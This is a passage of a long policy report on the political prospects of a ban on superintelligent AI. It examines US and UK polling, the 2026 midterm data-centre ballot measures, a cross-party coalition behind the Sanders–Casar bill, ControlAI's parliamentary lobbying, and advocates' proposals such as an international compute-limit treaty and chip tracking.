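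The nearest substitute is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September. It found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were worried about jobs and optimistic about scientific advances. Many might accept a ban that left medical AI alone but oppose one they thought would end medical AI.

The argument about China may be weaker than politicians assume. Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China was a highly important goal for AI policy, far fewer than said so of human control. But the poll asked people to rate each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters in which competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more people thought AI helped (38%) than hurt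 (32%). In the same poll, 56% thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped, so the industry would have trouble presenting a ban as a threat to jobs.

The Sanders–Casar package could lose a quarter of its supporters and still have 51%. The pause in Politico's poll has no majority to lose.

Republicans would probably be easier than Democrats to talk out of supporting a ban. Politico found that Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, while voters on the left favoured it by 58% to 28%. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Republicans also cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, the subjects that opponents of a ban would raise most. The gap between the parties was smaller in the Data for Progress poll, where 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats backed the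 package.

People who support restrictions often fear more ordinary harms than extinction. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A law that only banned superintelligence would do little about hacking and job losses, which worry about twice as many people. Legislators could address those worries with narrower laws and leave superintelligence legal.

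### What voters said on election day

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of midterm voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. In a March poll for NBC, 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Opinion of AI may have worsened between the two polls, but the questions differed and many registered voters skip midterms.

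In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. This is the best evidence that AI has become a salient issue, but it is fairly weak because the question combined AI with data centres. The 56% could include voters who were angry about their electricity bills and had never heard of superintelligence.

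Voters could also call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten said this about government corruption and about as many about the cost of living, so 56% for data centres is modest by comparison. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but "not the most crucial issue". This probably isn't independent confirmation, since American broadcasters share much of their exit polling.

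When American voters had to choose one issue, 39% picked the economy and 33% the state of democracy, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Immigration, health, foreign policy and crime shared the rest, and AI wasn't one of the six options. Only 4% chose foreign policy, even though the United States was at war with Iran. An issue can therefore matter to many people even if very few rank it first.

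Asking people to name the most important issue in their own words would measure salience better, but the published exit-poll results include no such question. There is limited evidence from northern Florida, where Black Voters Matter canvassers ask people about their problems before asking them to vote. Jamil Davis, an organiser with the group, said people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time", according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). His account covers one area and concerns the cost of electricity.

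The Democrats' victory is weak evidence of how much voters care about AI, because so many people were voting against the president. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters in a separate Associated Press survey as exhausted and exasperated by him.

### The data-centre votes

The final count was 41 ballot measures on data centres on 3 November, according to both *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Early reports said there were about 45 measures and that 33 restrictive ones had passed. Engadget took these figures from a tracking website on the morning after the election, when six more results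 were still projections and five places had reported no votes.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The 27 include five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were not binding, so Mother Jones exaggerates when it says voters banned or halted construction everywhere except Harwood.

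Local campaigners won even though technology companies and their allies outspent them, by about 100 to 1 according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group quoted by Mother Jones. The group has an interest in making the victory look heroic, but even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the companies' spending achieved almost nothing.

The United States has no national referendum, so a federal ban would have to go through Congress, and local ballot results are a poor guide to what would happen there. A ballot measure puts one question to voters, who can oppose a data centre without giving up anything else they want. In a congressional election, a voter who favours a superintelligence ban may have to choose between a candidate who agrees with her about AI and one who agrees with her about taxes. Ballot measures therefore show what voters prefer, but provide little evidence of how much they would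 sacrifice for it.

The measures also dealt with problems other than superintelligence. National Law Review lists power demand, building size, farmland, water, noise and local consent. Many of the restrictions apply only above 25 megawatts, so they cover huge data centres but not ordinary ones. Landes calls a vote against a nearby server campus a decision about permits and who pays the costs. A town that bans data centres doesn't stop anyone from training a superintelligent system in the next county, and many of its residents might not object to that training.

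The towns that voted weren't typical either. About half the measures were in Ohio, and citizens' petitions started more than half of them, so the votes tended to happen where opponents had already organised. But about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll also opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country.

CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Dislike of AI may turn people against data centres, or rising electricity bills may turn them against AI. If the second explanation is right, lower bills could improve some of these voters' views of AI.

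### Whether AI is salient enough

Culpepper found that business loses power as an issue becomes more salient (see section 2), but gave no threshold for when this happens. Politicians' behaviour suggests it has already happened with data centres. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, both won after making opposition to them central to their campaigns. Most Republican voters told CBS News that they didn't want a new data centre in their area, so Republican legislators take a risk by defending them.

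Voters can punish a party over an issue only if they see a difference between the parties, and on AI most of them don't. In NBC's March poll, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs". In an October AP-NORC poll, few people said either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

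A senator deciding whether to support a ban would care more about how many people on each side would change their vote over it than about the 68% who favour it. In a state with a million voters who divide as in the Data for Progress poll, 680,000 support the package and 250,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 3% of the opponents vote on that issue alone, the senator gains 6,800 votes by backing the ban and loses 7,500. She loses more votes than she gains whenever opponents are more than 2.7 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. That could easily happen if the opponents include people who build data centres or have most of their savings in AI shares.

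A Republican senator takes a greater risk by supporting a ban. If his voters divide over it as Trump's voters did over a pause, with 44% in favor and 40% opposed, he loses votes once opponents are more than 1.1 times as likely as supporters to act on their opinion. Advertising by AI companies might produce a difference that small, and a ban can't pass the Senate without several senators in his position.

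## Can a coalition of left and right pass a ban?

A coalition of left and right could plausibly pass a law requiring AI companies to submit to testing, but there is little sign yet that it could pass a ban on superintelligence. Its members agree that people must stay in control of AI and that a few technology executives have too much power. They have signed statements and appeared on stage together, but news reports on the Sanders–Casar bill name no Republican sponsor.

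Democrats and aligned independents will hold 56 Senate seats from January. If they all backed a ban, it would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

### From a statement to an assembly

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

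The two conditions made the statement easier to sign. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill has no such conditions, so a signatory could consistently oppose the bill.

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met secretly in a New Orleans hotel, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an account on the Institute for Family Studies site. Guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and people who had once urged Sanders to run for president.

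In March the group released the Pro-Human AI Declaration. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it has 34 principles under five themes, including human control, corporate accountability and avoiding concentrations of power. With so many principles, a union can sign mainly to hold employers accountable and a church mainly to protect family life, without either caring much about superintelligence.

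The institute then held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, a week before Sanders introduced his bill. Nearly 300 people attended, including parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders spoke and Bannon followed him.

Both men attacked the industry's leaders as oligarchs, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the technology from the Chinese Communist Party and send home Chinese nationals in American laboratories. It would be hard to do both, because a treaty needs inspectors and technical contact between the two countries, and Bannon wants to cut off such contact.

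The coalition's members have more in common on moral questions. A socialist and a conservative Christian can both object to building humanity's successor, even if they disagree about taxes. In October Sanders wrote a column for The Atlantic against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human nature. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV reports that he sided with Pope Leo XIV, who had written that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had attacked transhumanism a year earlier in a speech that his office published as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). He argued that transhumanists reject the worth of the common man.

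### Support from inside the companies

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

Their support carries some weight because they know the technology and might lose money or their jobs if the bill passed. But they are a handful of people in companies with thousands of employees. Employees may have more influence over their own executives than over Congress. OpenAI staff had already helped persuade Greg Brockman to withdraw a planned donation to the industry's super PAC (section 7).

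### How ControlAI recruits in Westminster

ControlAI's British campaign works mainly through private meetings. ControlAI says its staff have briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office about the risk of extinction since November 2024. It asks those who agree with it to add their names and photographs to its website. It also gives members of the public a tool for writing to their MPs and organises them into local chapters. An MP who wants to do more can take up the bill its lawyers have drafted, which saves a backbencher with a small staff months of work.

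Alex Sobel is one of the few people who have gone through most of these stages. He signed the campaign statement, proposed the emergency shutdown power and then presented the bill.

| What legislators did | How many |
|---|---|
| Attended a ControlAI briefing | More than 150 |
| Supported the campaign statement | More than 125 |
| Asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill | More than 70 |
| Supported the shutdown amendment | More than 10 MPs |
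| Presented the bill | 1 |

The figure for the statement comes from Sobel's own PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. ControlAI seems to persuade a large share of the people it meets. If every supporter attended a briefing before signing, it won over about four in five of those it briefed. The true rate is probably lower, because some legislators may have signed without a meeting. Those who agree to a meeting are also likely to be worried already, so the campaign shouldn't expect the same success with the rest.

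Signing also commits them to very little. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a ban. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails, official recognition of the threat, and serious investment in British AI. Ministers could provide the recognition and investment without banning anything.

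The 120 people on the published list of supporters are 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. The MPs make up about 7% of the House of Commons. At the 2024 election, 25 of them stood for Labour, three for the Conservatives and none for Reform UK. Most of the Conservative supporters are in the House of Lords, which can usually delay a bill but not stop it.

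The campaign is therefore cross-party, but the MPs who support it lean heavily to the left. Their support may be enough to pass a ban if a Labour government adopts one. It would do less to stop a later right-wing government from repealing the ban, because few of that government's own MPs would be on record in favour of it.

### Sponsors in Congress

In Washington, Sanders tried something similar on a smaller scale. He invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing with Hinton and two other experts on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. No senator is known to have sponsored the bill as a result.

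A senator or representative who sponsors a bill endorses its text, including every clause an opponent might quote in an advertisement. Besides Sanders and Casar, The Standard names only one original sponsor, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona. The full list may be longer, but it probably included no Republicans by late November, because a Republican sponsoring a bill by two of the best-known progressives in Congress would have been news.

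Rep. Greg Casar has had trouble getting Republicans to sign even milder requests. According to his office, 18 other House members, all Democrats, signed his letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of AI companies. In a Republican House, a letter pressing the speaker to act was always going to look partisan, so the lack of Republican signatures is weaker evidence than a refusal to sponsor the bill.

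Republicans who distrust AI companies have proposed other laws. Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced systems. Companies that broke its rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That minimum is small for the largest developers. It is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter of 2026.

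By June 2026 Hawley's bill had one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. Only one of the 15 Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, which was considering it, had signed on. This is a discouraging sign for a ban, since even a conservative's bill with no ban, no prison terms and no new department attracted almost no cosponsors.

Hawley has also worked with Democrats on bills to make companies report layoffs caused by AI and to keep companion chatbots away from children. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that relied on safety plans and outside audits (section 6). With bills like these, legislators can tell worried voters that they are acting on AI without having to support a ban.

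Some campaigners also prefer milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has a background in Republican politics, gave Sanders and Casar credit but declined to endorse their ban. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

### Where the allies disagree

The new federal department may be the hardest part of the Sanders–Casar bill for conservatives to accept. In early September, the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Trump's commerce secretary and science adviser had co-hosted the talks. Hawley avoided this problem by using an existing department, the one responsible for nuclear weapons. Sanders could do the same without weakening the ban, though that department would need many more AI specialists.

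Any enforcer would also answer to the president. Sanders told the assembly that Trump's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing", yet Sanders's bill would let Trump choose the person who regulates it. If Republicans accepted that arrangement and then lost the White House in 2028, a Democrat would have the same power. Left and right can more easily share a distrust of the companies. Bannon told the same audience that technology leaders have money and power but not the public's trust, WYSO reported, and he refused to give them "carte blanche".

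Johnson, by contrast, has said that companies, not Congress, must be responsible for safety, and that a moratorium would let China win the race. Casar answers that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

The allies also differ over punishment. Hawley would fine companies, while Sanders would imprison people and dissolve companies. Executives might treat a fine as a business expense, so Sanders's penalties would deter them more. But a senator who distrusts federal prosecutors may not want to let them seek a 20-year sentence for "reckless" research.

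Disagreement over state AI laws could also divide the coalition. Many of its members fought to protect those laws, and a federal ban wouldn't have to override any of them. But the AI industry might agree to stop fighting a narrow ban if Congress also blocked state AI laws. Republicans who want a single national standard might accept that trade, while unions and consumer groups would probably reject it, as they rejected the draft in June.

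Republican and Democratic voters differ less over data centres than the policies on offer do. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction altogether, as Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. House Republicans preferred a bill to shield households from higher electricity costs. Voters who object only to those costs might be content with the Republican bill and lose interest in a moratorium. Even the coalition's labour wing could split, because some construction union members build data centres.

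Sanders and Hawley both claim to speak for workers who might lose their jobs to AI. But Casar wants to tax AI to pay for a jobs programme, Semafor reported in *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*, and few Republicans would vote for a new tax. A superintelligence bill could leave out jobs, though union members might then ask what the bill does for them.

### Why 99 votes against something are not 60 for something else

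In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws (section 6). More than 140 groups had campaigned for its removal, according to Demand Progress (2025), which led them. Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Others objected on principle to the federal government overruling the states. To defeat it together, they only had to agree that the moratorium was worse than keeping the existing law.

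To pass a law, the coalition's members must agree on one text. Suppose 75 senators vote down a moratorium on state AI laws. Of these, 25 want the states to regulate AI, 25 want federal testing and 25 want a federal ban on superintelligence. If the senators who want a ban then propose one, they need 35 more votes to reach 60. Some of the senators who defended the states will vote against it because they don't want a new federal power either.

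The Senate's 60-vote rule makes it even harder to pass a bill than to block one. Opponents don't have to offer an alternative, but supporters have to agree on how to define superintelligence, what the penalties should be and who would enforce the ban, and any of these choices could lose them the last few votes.

### Whether the coalition can hold

Left and right have passed difficult laws together before. The First Step Act of 2018 shortened some federal prison sentences, and its backers included both the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Koch network. The two groups disagreed on most other issues, and even on why the sentences were wrong. The Senate passed the act by 87 votes to 12.

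A narrow ban could follow that example. Casar's planned bill against self-improving AI might need no new department, tax or treaty, which would remove most of the disagreements above. Voters don't yet associate the issue with either party (section 10), so a Republican senator could support the bill without appearing to change sides. Bannon could help protect that senator in a primary, where the most committed conservatives vote. The religious objection to replacing humanity doesn't depend on economic policy, so it could outlast any quarrel over data centres or jobs.

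But Trump supported the First Step Act, and the Republican leader of the Senate allowed a vote only after Trump pressed for one. On AI, Trump is the main opponent. The day before the assembly, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", a word he has long used about climate change.

Climate policy is the more worrying precedent. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to limit emissions, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. Climate action had become associated with the Democrats, even though the scientific evidence had not weakened.

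The same could happen to superintelligence. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that the leading opponents of superintelligence in Congress want the ban to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates. The environmental group Food & Water Watch is gathering signatures for the bill on a page run by Daily Kos, a liberal website. The day after the midterms, Ansari asked for a pause and a ban to top "the Democratic agenda". These efforts may win Democratic support, but they may also give Republicans a reason to see the ban as a Democratic project. Some people will oppose the ban for nonpartisan reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* mentions a man who told Ansari that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because medical research using AI might save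 his life.

While Trump is president, climate legislation looks like a closer precedent than the First Step Act. A Republican who supports a ban now would oppose the leader of his party and help Democratic presidential candidates. After January 2029, he might no longer be opposing his party's leader, and he might not be helping Democrats either if the next Republican nominee shares Bannon's view. An earlier test will come when Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill in the new Congress. They could let a Republican such as Hawley be the lead sponsor of a narrow version, but they would have to let him decide much of its content.

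## What do advocates propose for overcoming these pressures?

Advocates of a ban have detailed plans for binding rival countries and for having a law ready before a crisis, but they have planned very little for the people who would lose money from it. Some of their proposals work against each other. Narrowing a ban makes it easier to pass but may leave out the dangerous system, and making it hard to repeal gives its opponents more reason to fight it.

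### Keeping existing AI legal

ControlAI responds to the fear of economic loss by proposing a narrow ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and competitiveness. He says ControlAI has given congressional offices in both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. The Labour supporter of a ban who wrote for LabourList urged his party to take the same approach by outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence, letting "specialised and tool-like AI" thrive, and making the existing AI Security Institute the regulator.

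This makes political sense because most of the immediate economic cost estimated in section 5 came from restrictions that went beyond superintelligence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would have no reason to oppose such a law.

Investors are harder to reassure. Peter Barnett points out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. When Anthropic listed in November, it was briefly worth more than 40 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. Its revenue had probably grown by then, but few investors would pay that much for a company whose products were never going to improve.

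Suppose investors value an AI developer at $100 billion, of which $30 billion is for the models it already sells, $50 billion for better models that fall short of superintelligence, and $20 billion for superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone should cost them $20 billion, and a halt to all frontier training should cost them $70 billion. But if they see an even chance that regulators will extend the narrow ban to the better models, they will value the company at $45 billion less. Uncertainty about the limit accounts for $25 billion of that loss, so sponsors could reassure investors considerably by defining the limit clearly. ControlAI's British draft doesn't do this, because it leaves ministers to define much of the limit later in regulations.

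A clear limit may prevent nothing if it is set too high, because developers can't reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models and developing specialised AI such as self-driving cars, but it would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. It would also restrict research into better training methods. Miotti and the MIRI researchers both promise to leave existing AI alone, but only Miotti's proposal would preserve the $50 billion that investors expect from better models.

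### Paying the people who lose

Advocates do not appear to have a plan for compensating savers, retraining workers or supporting the economy after a market fall. The summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar mentions none of these. Sanders's earlier moratorium on data centres would last until safeguards ensured that AI's economic gains benefit workers, according to his office. That condition concerns sharing AI's profits, which a ban would reduce. Casar's idea of taxing AI to fund a jobs programme has a similar problem, because the tax would raise less just as more people needed the jobs.

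The most specific offer is for the owners of AI chips. Under the MIRI plan, governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings and subsidise the electricity. This is meant to get small owners to report chips that inspectors might otherwise miss. It wouldn't help an electrician who loses a data-centre contract or the nurse with an index fund.

Compensating shareholders in full would be unrealistic. In McCluskey's model of a pause, they are still down $12.7 trillion after a year, about 40% of annual US output. Helping workers would cost far less. If 300,000 construction workers lost their jobs, paying each of them $60,000 for a year would cost the government $18 billion, or about 0.06% of output. Such an offer might keep some building unions from opposing a ban. Paying AI companies, as Germany paid its nuclear utilities, would be awkward for Casar, who has also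 sponsored a resolution against bailing them out.

### An agreement that binds rivals

Miotti accepts that a national law can't stop another country from building superintelligence, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on the two bills. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Opponents doubt that an agreement will follow. The conservative site RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) asks who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the Senate has no authority in Papua New Guinea.

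The MIRI draft is the most complete response to these pressures. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want the two countries to lead a coalition and run its executive council. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, which a data centre with 100,000 of them could pass in under three hours.

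Countries that joined the agreement would impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if it had not joined.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no such agreement is politically possible today. They therefore describe six stages by which governments might reach one, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The last column below is a rough judgement of what each stage would cost AI companies.

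| Stage | What governments would do | Cost to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | Almost none |
| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance | Some loss of secrecy |
| 3 | They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking each other's chips | Low until the limits take effect |
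| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Frontier training stops |
| 5 | Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on preparing society for it | Frontier training remains stopped |
| 6 | They build superintelligence safely | Restrictions ease |

The plan is a pause that could last decades, because it ends with superintelligence, while the Sanders–Casar bill contains a permanent ban. Governments may find the pause easier to accept, since they would not have to give up superintelligence for good.

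Almost the entire burden of the staged plan falls in stage four, so a president could complete the first two stages, claim credit for acting on AI and stop there. Delay also weakens the limit, because training methods keep improving (section 5). If they became three times as efficient each year and governments spent four years on the early stages, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today, roughly four times the estimate for GPT-4. Governments would have to negotiate a lower limit than the one in the draft.

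The plan would also give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this, but they think granting these powers is less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence.

### Keeping a later halt possible

Peter Barnett's recommendations are meant to ensure that a government can still stop AI development if it decides to do so in a few years. They wouldn't stop any development themselves.

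He wants governments to find out who has AI chips now and to require new chips to report their location, with a mechanism that disables any chip that stops reporting. Small customers would mostly rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, so that most chips stayed in a few large data centres. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep the number of factories small. Governments would also fund research into ways of telling whether a chip is training a model or running one, so that they could halt training without switching off every chip.

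Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and the law would protect employees who revealed problems. Barnett also suggests permanent inspectors inside the companies, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. The United States and China could start exchanging some of this information to build trust.

A senator who doubts that superintelligence is near could support most of this, because it costs little and commits her to nothing further. But steering customers towards rented computing would bring more business to the hyperscalers, which already have some of the largest lobbying operations. Barnett also warns that countries expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips, so preparing for a halt could make it harder to enforce.

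### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature could also pass a ban today that would take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. For example, the law might halt all training above a certain size once a government laboratory found that a model could do a month of AI research without help. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away should have little to lose by supporting such a law, and investors who share that view would have little reason to sell.

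Existing proposals come close to this but are not automatic. Sobel's shutdown amendment would let a minister act in an emergency. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza describes such an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of severe harm to human life, national security or critical infrastructure. Ministers would also have to report on possible causes, including superintelligence. In July, Republicans and Democrats in the United States sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which Mynet says would make companies keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems. Neither proposal would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

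American states have shown that a trigger can work when nobody can dispute that it has happened. Thirteen had laws ready to ban abortion if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. It did so in June 2022, and most of the bans were in force by the end of August. AI capabilities are much harder to establish than a court ruling. Barnett says existing tests often miss important abilities and that there are no clear points of no return, so a government might learn that a model was dangerous only after someone had trained it, when containing it would be much harder.

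Legislators can also change the law as the trigger approaches. In 2011 Congress passed spending cuts that would take effect automatically if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then voted several times to relax them. If the AI industry were still growing as its trigger approached, it would have more money to lobby for similar changes.

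Other advocates want a complete law ready for when an incident changes politicians' minds. ControlAI wrote its British draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, before any MP had presented it. Germany's quick decision to close its reactors after Fukushima shows why this could matter, because parliament already had an earlier phase-out law to work from. Miotti saw a "prime opportunity" in the public outcry after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and warned that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

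That outcry and the attack on Hugging Face have so far helped produce bills but no ban. A ban may take something much worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in Westminster that there was a serious chance of a Chernobyl-sized disaster, such as coordinated sabotage of banks or power grids. Advocates who count on such a warning also have to hope that people survive the first major disaster.

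### Refusing, exposing and matching the money

In March 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez urged politicians, especially Democrats, to pledge not to take AI money. She predicted that such money would "end up being toxic anyway", according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*. Candidates might sign a pledge like the existing No Big Tech Money, which covers contributions above $200 from the corporate political committees, named executives and lobbyists of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not from ordinary employees. It doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia or Andreessen Horowitz, though the organisers could easily add them.

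A pledge can't stop super PAC spending, because the groups spend independently and the candidate has nothing to return. Leading the Future endorsed Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, and one of its committees disclosed spending $275,555 to support her. Her spokesperson said she hadn't sought the endorsement. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that she appeared to backtrack soon after its reporter contacted the group. A candidate who denounces such support also risks prompting the group to spend on her opponent instead.

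Disclosure would at least let voters see who is paying. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, under names that gave no hint of the industry. Two of its examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to the network that wants stricter AI rules, so both sides benefit from vague names. In June the advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, which Common Dreams says tracks whom the largest AI super PAC supports and opposes, and how much it spends.

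But a tracker can't identify donors whom nonprofits can legally keep secret. The DISCLOSE Act would require politically active groups to name donors who give $10,000 or more. It failed in the Senate in 2022 with no Republican votes, and like a ban, it would need 60 votes to pass there.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart raised money of their own. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes their committees as a counterweight to the industry's. On the industry side, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, Axios reported. Carson and Stewart's committees raised less, and at least a quarter of it came from Anthropic (section 7). A company that trains frontier models may well fund candidates who want safety rules, but it has little reason to fund candidates who would forbid its research, so supporters of a ban can't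 count on this money.

Opponents can also easily attack advocates for taking money linked to AI developers. RedState repeats claims that Jaan Tallinn, who supports ControlAI, led an early investment round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board, and that ControlAI drafted Sanders's bill in London. The TIME article it quotes says only that the group wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. A hidden commercial motive is unlikely, because the bill could halt Anthropic's research and would probably make any stake in the company less valuable. The accusation could still do damage, and ControlAI could avoid it only by finding donors with no ties to the industry.

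### Briefing legislators directly

ControlAI's private briefings need much less money than an election campaign. About three staff members won the campaign's first 125 British supporters in 16 months. About 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters signed the campaign statement, according to lgonza. An assessment lgonza co-authored ranks the campaign among the fastest of the nine it compared. It discloses a conflict of interest, since lgonza and the co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

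They also counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. This matters because ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. The politicians ControlAI has persuaded are mostly backbenchers, and at its early pace it would need over eight more years to sign up half the House of Commons.

The most successful campaign in the comparison also used public pressure. From 2005, Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, winning an estimated five to ten supporters.

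A campaign can also lose many of its supporters in an election. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years recruiting MPs, but its number of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election.

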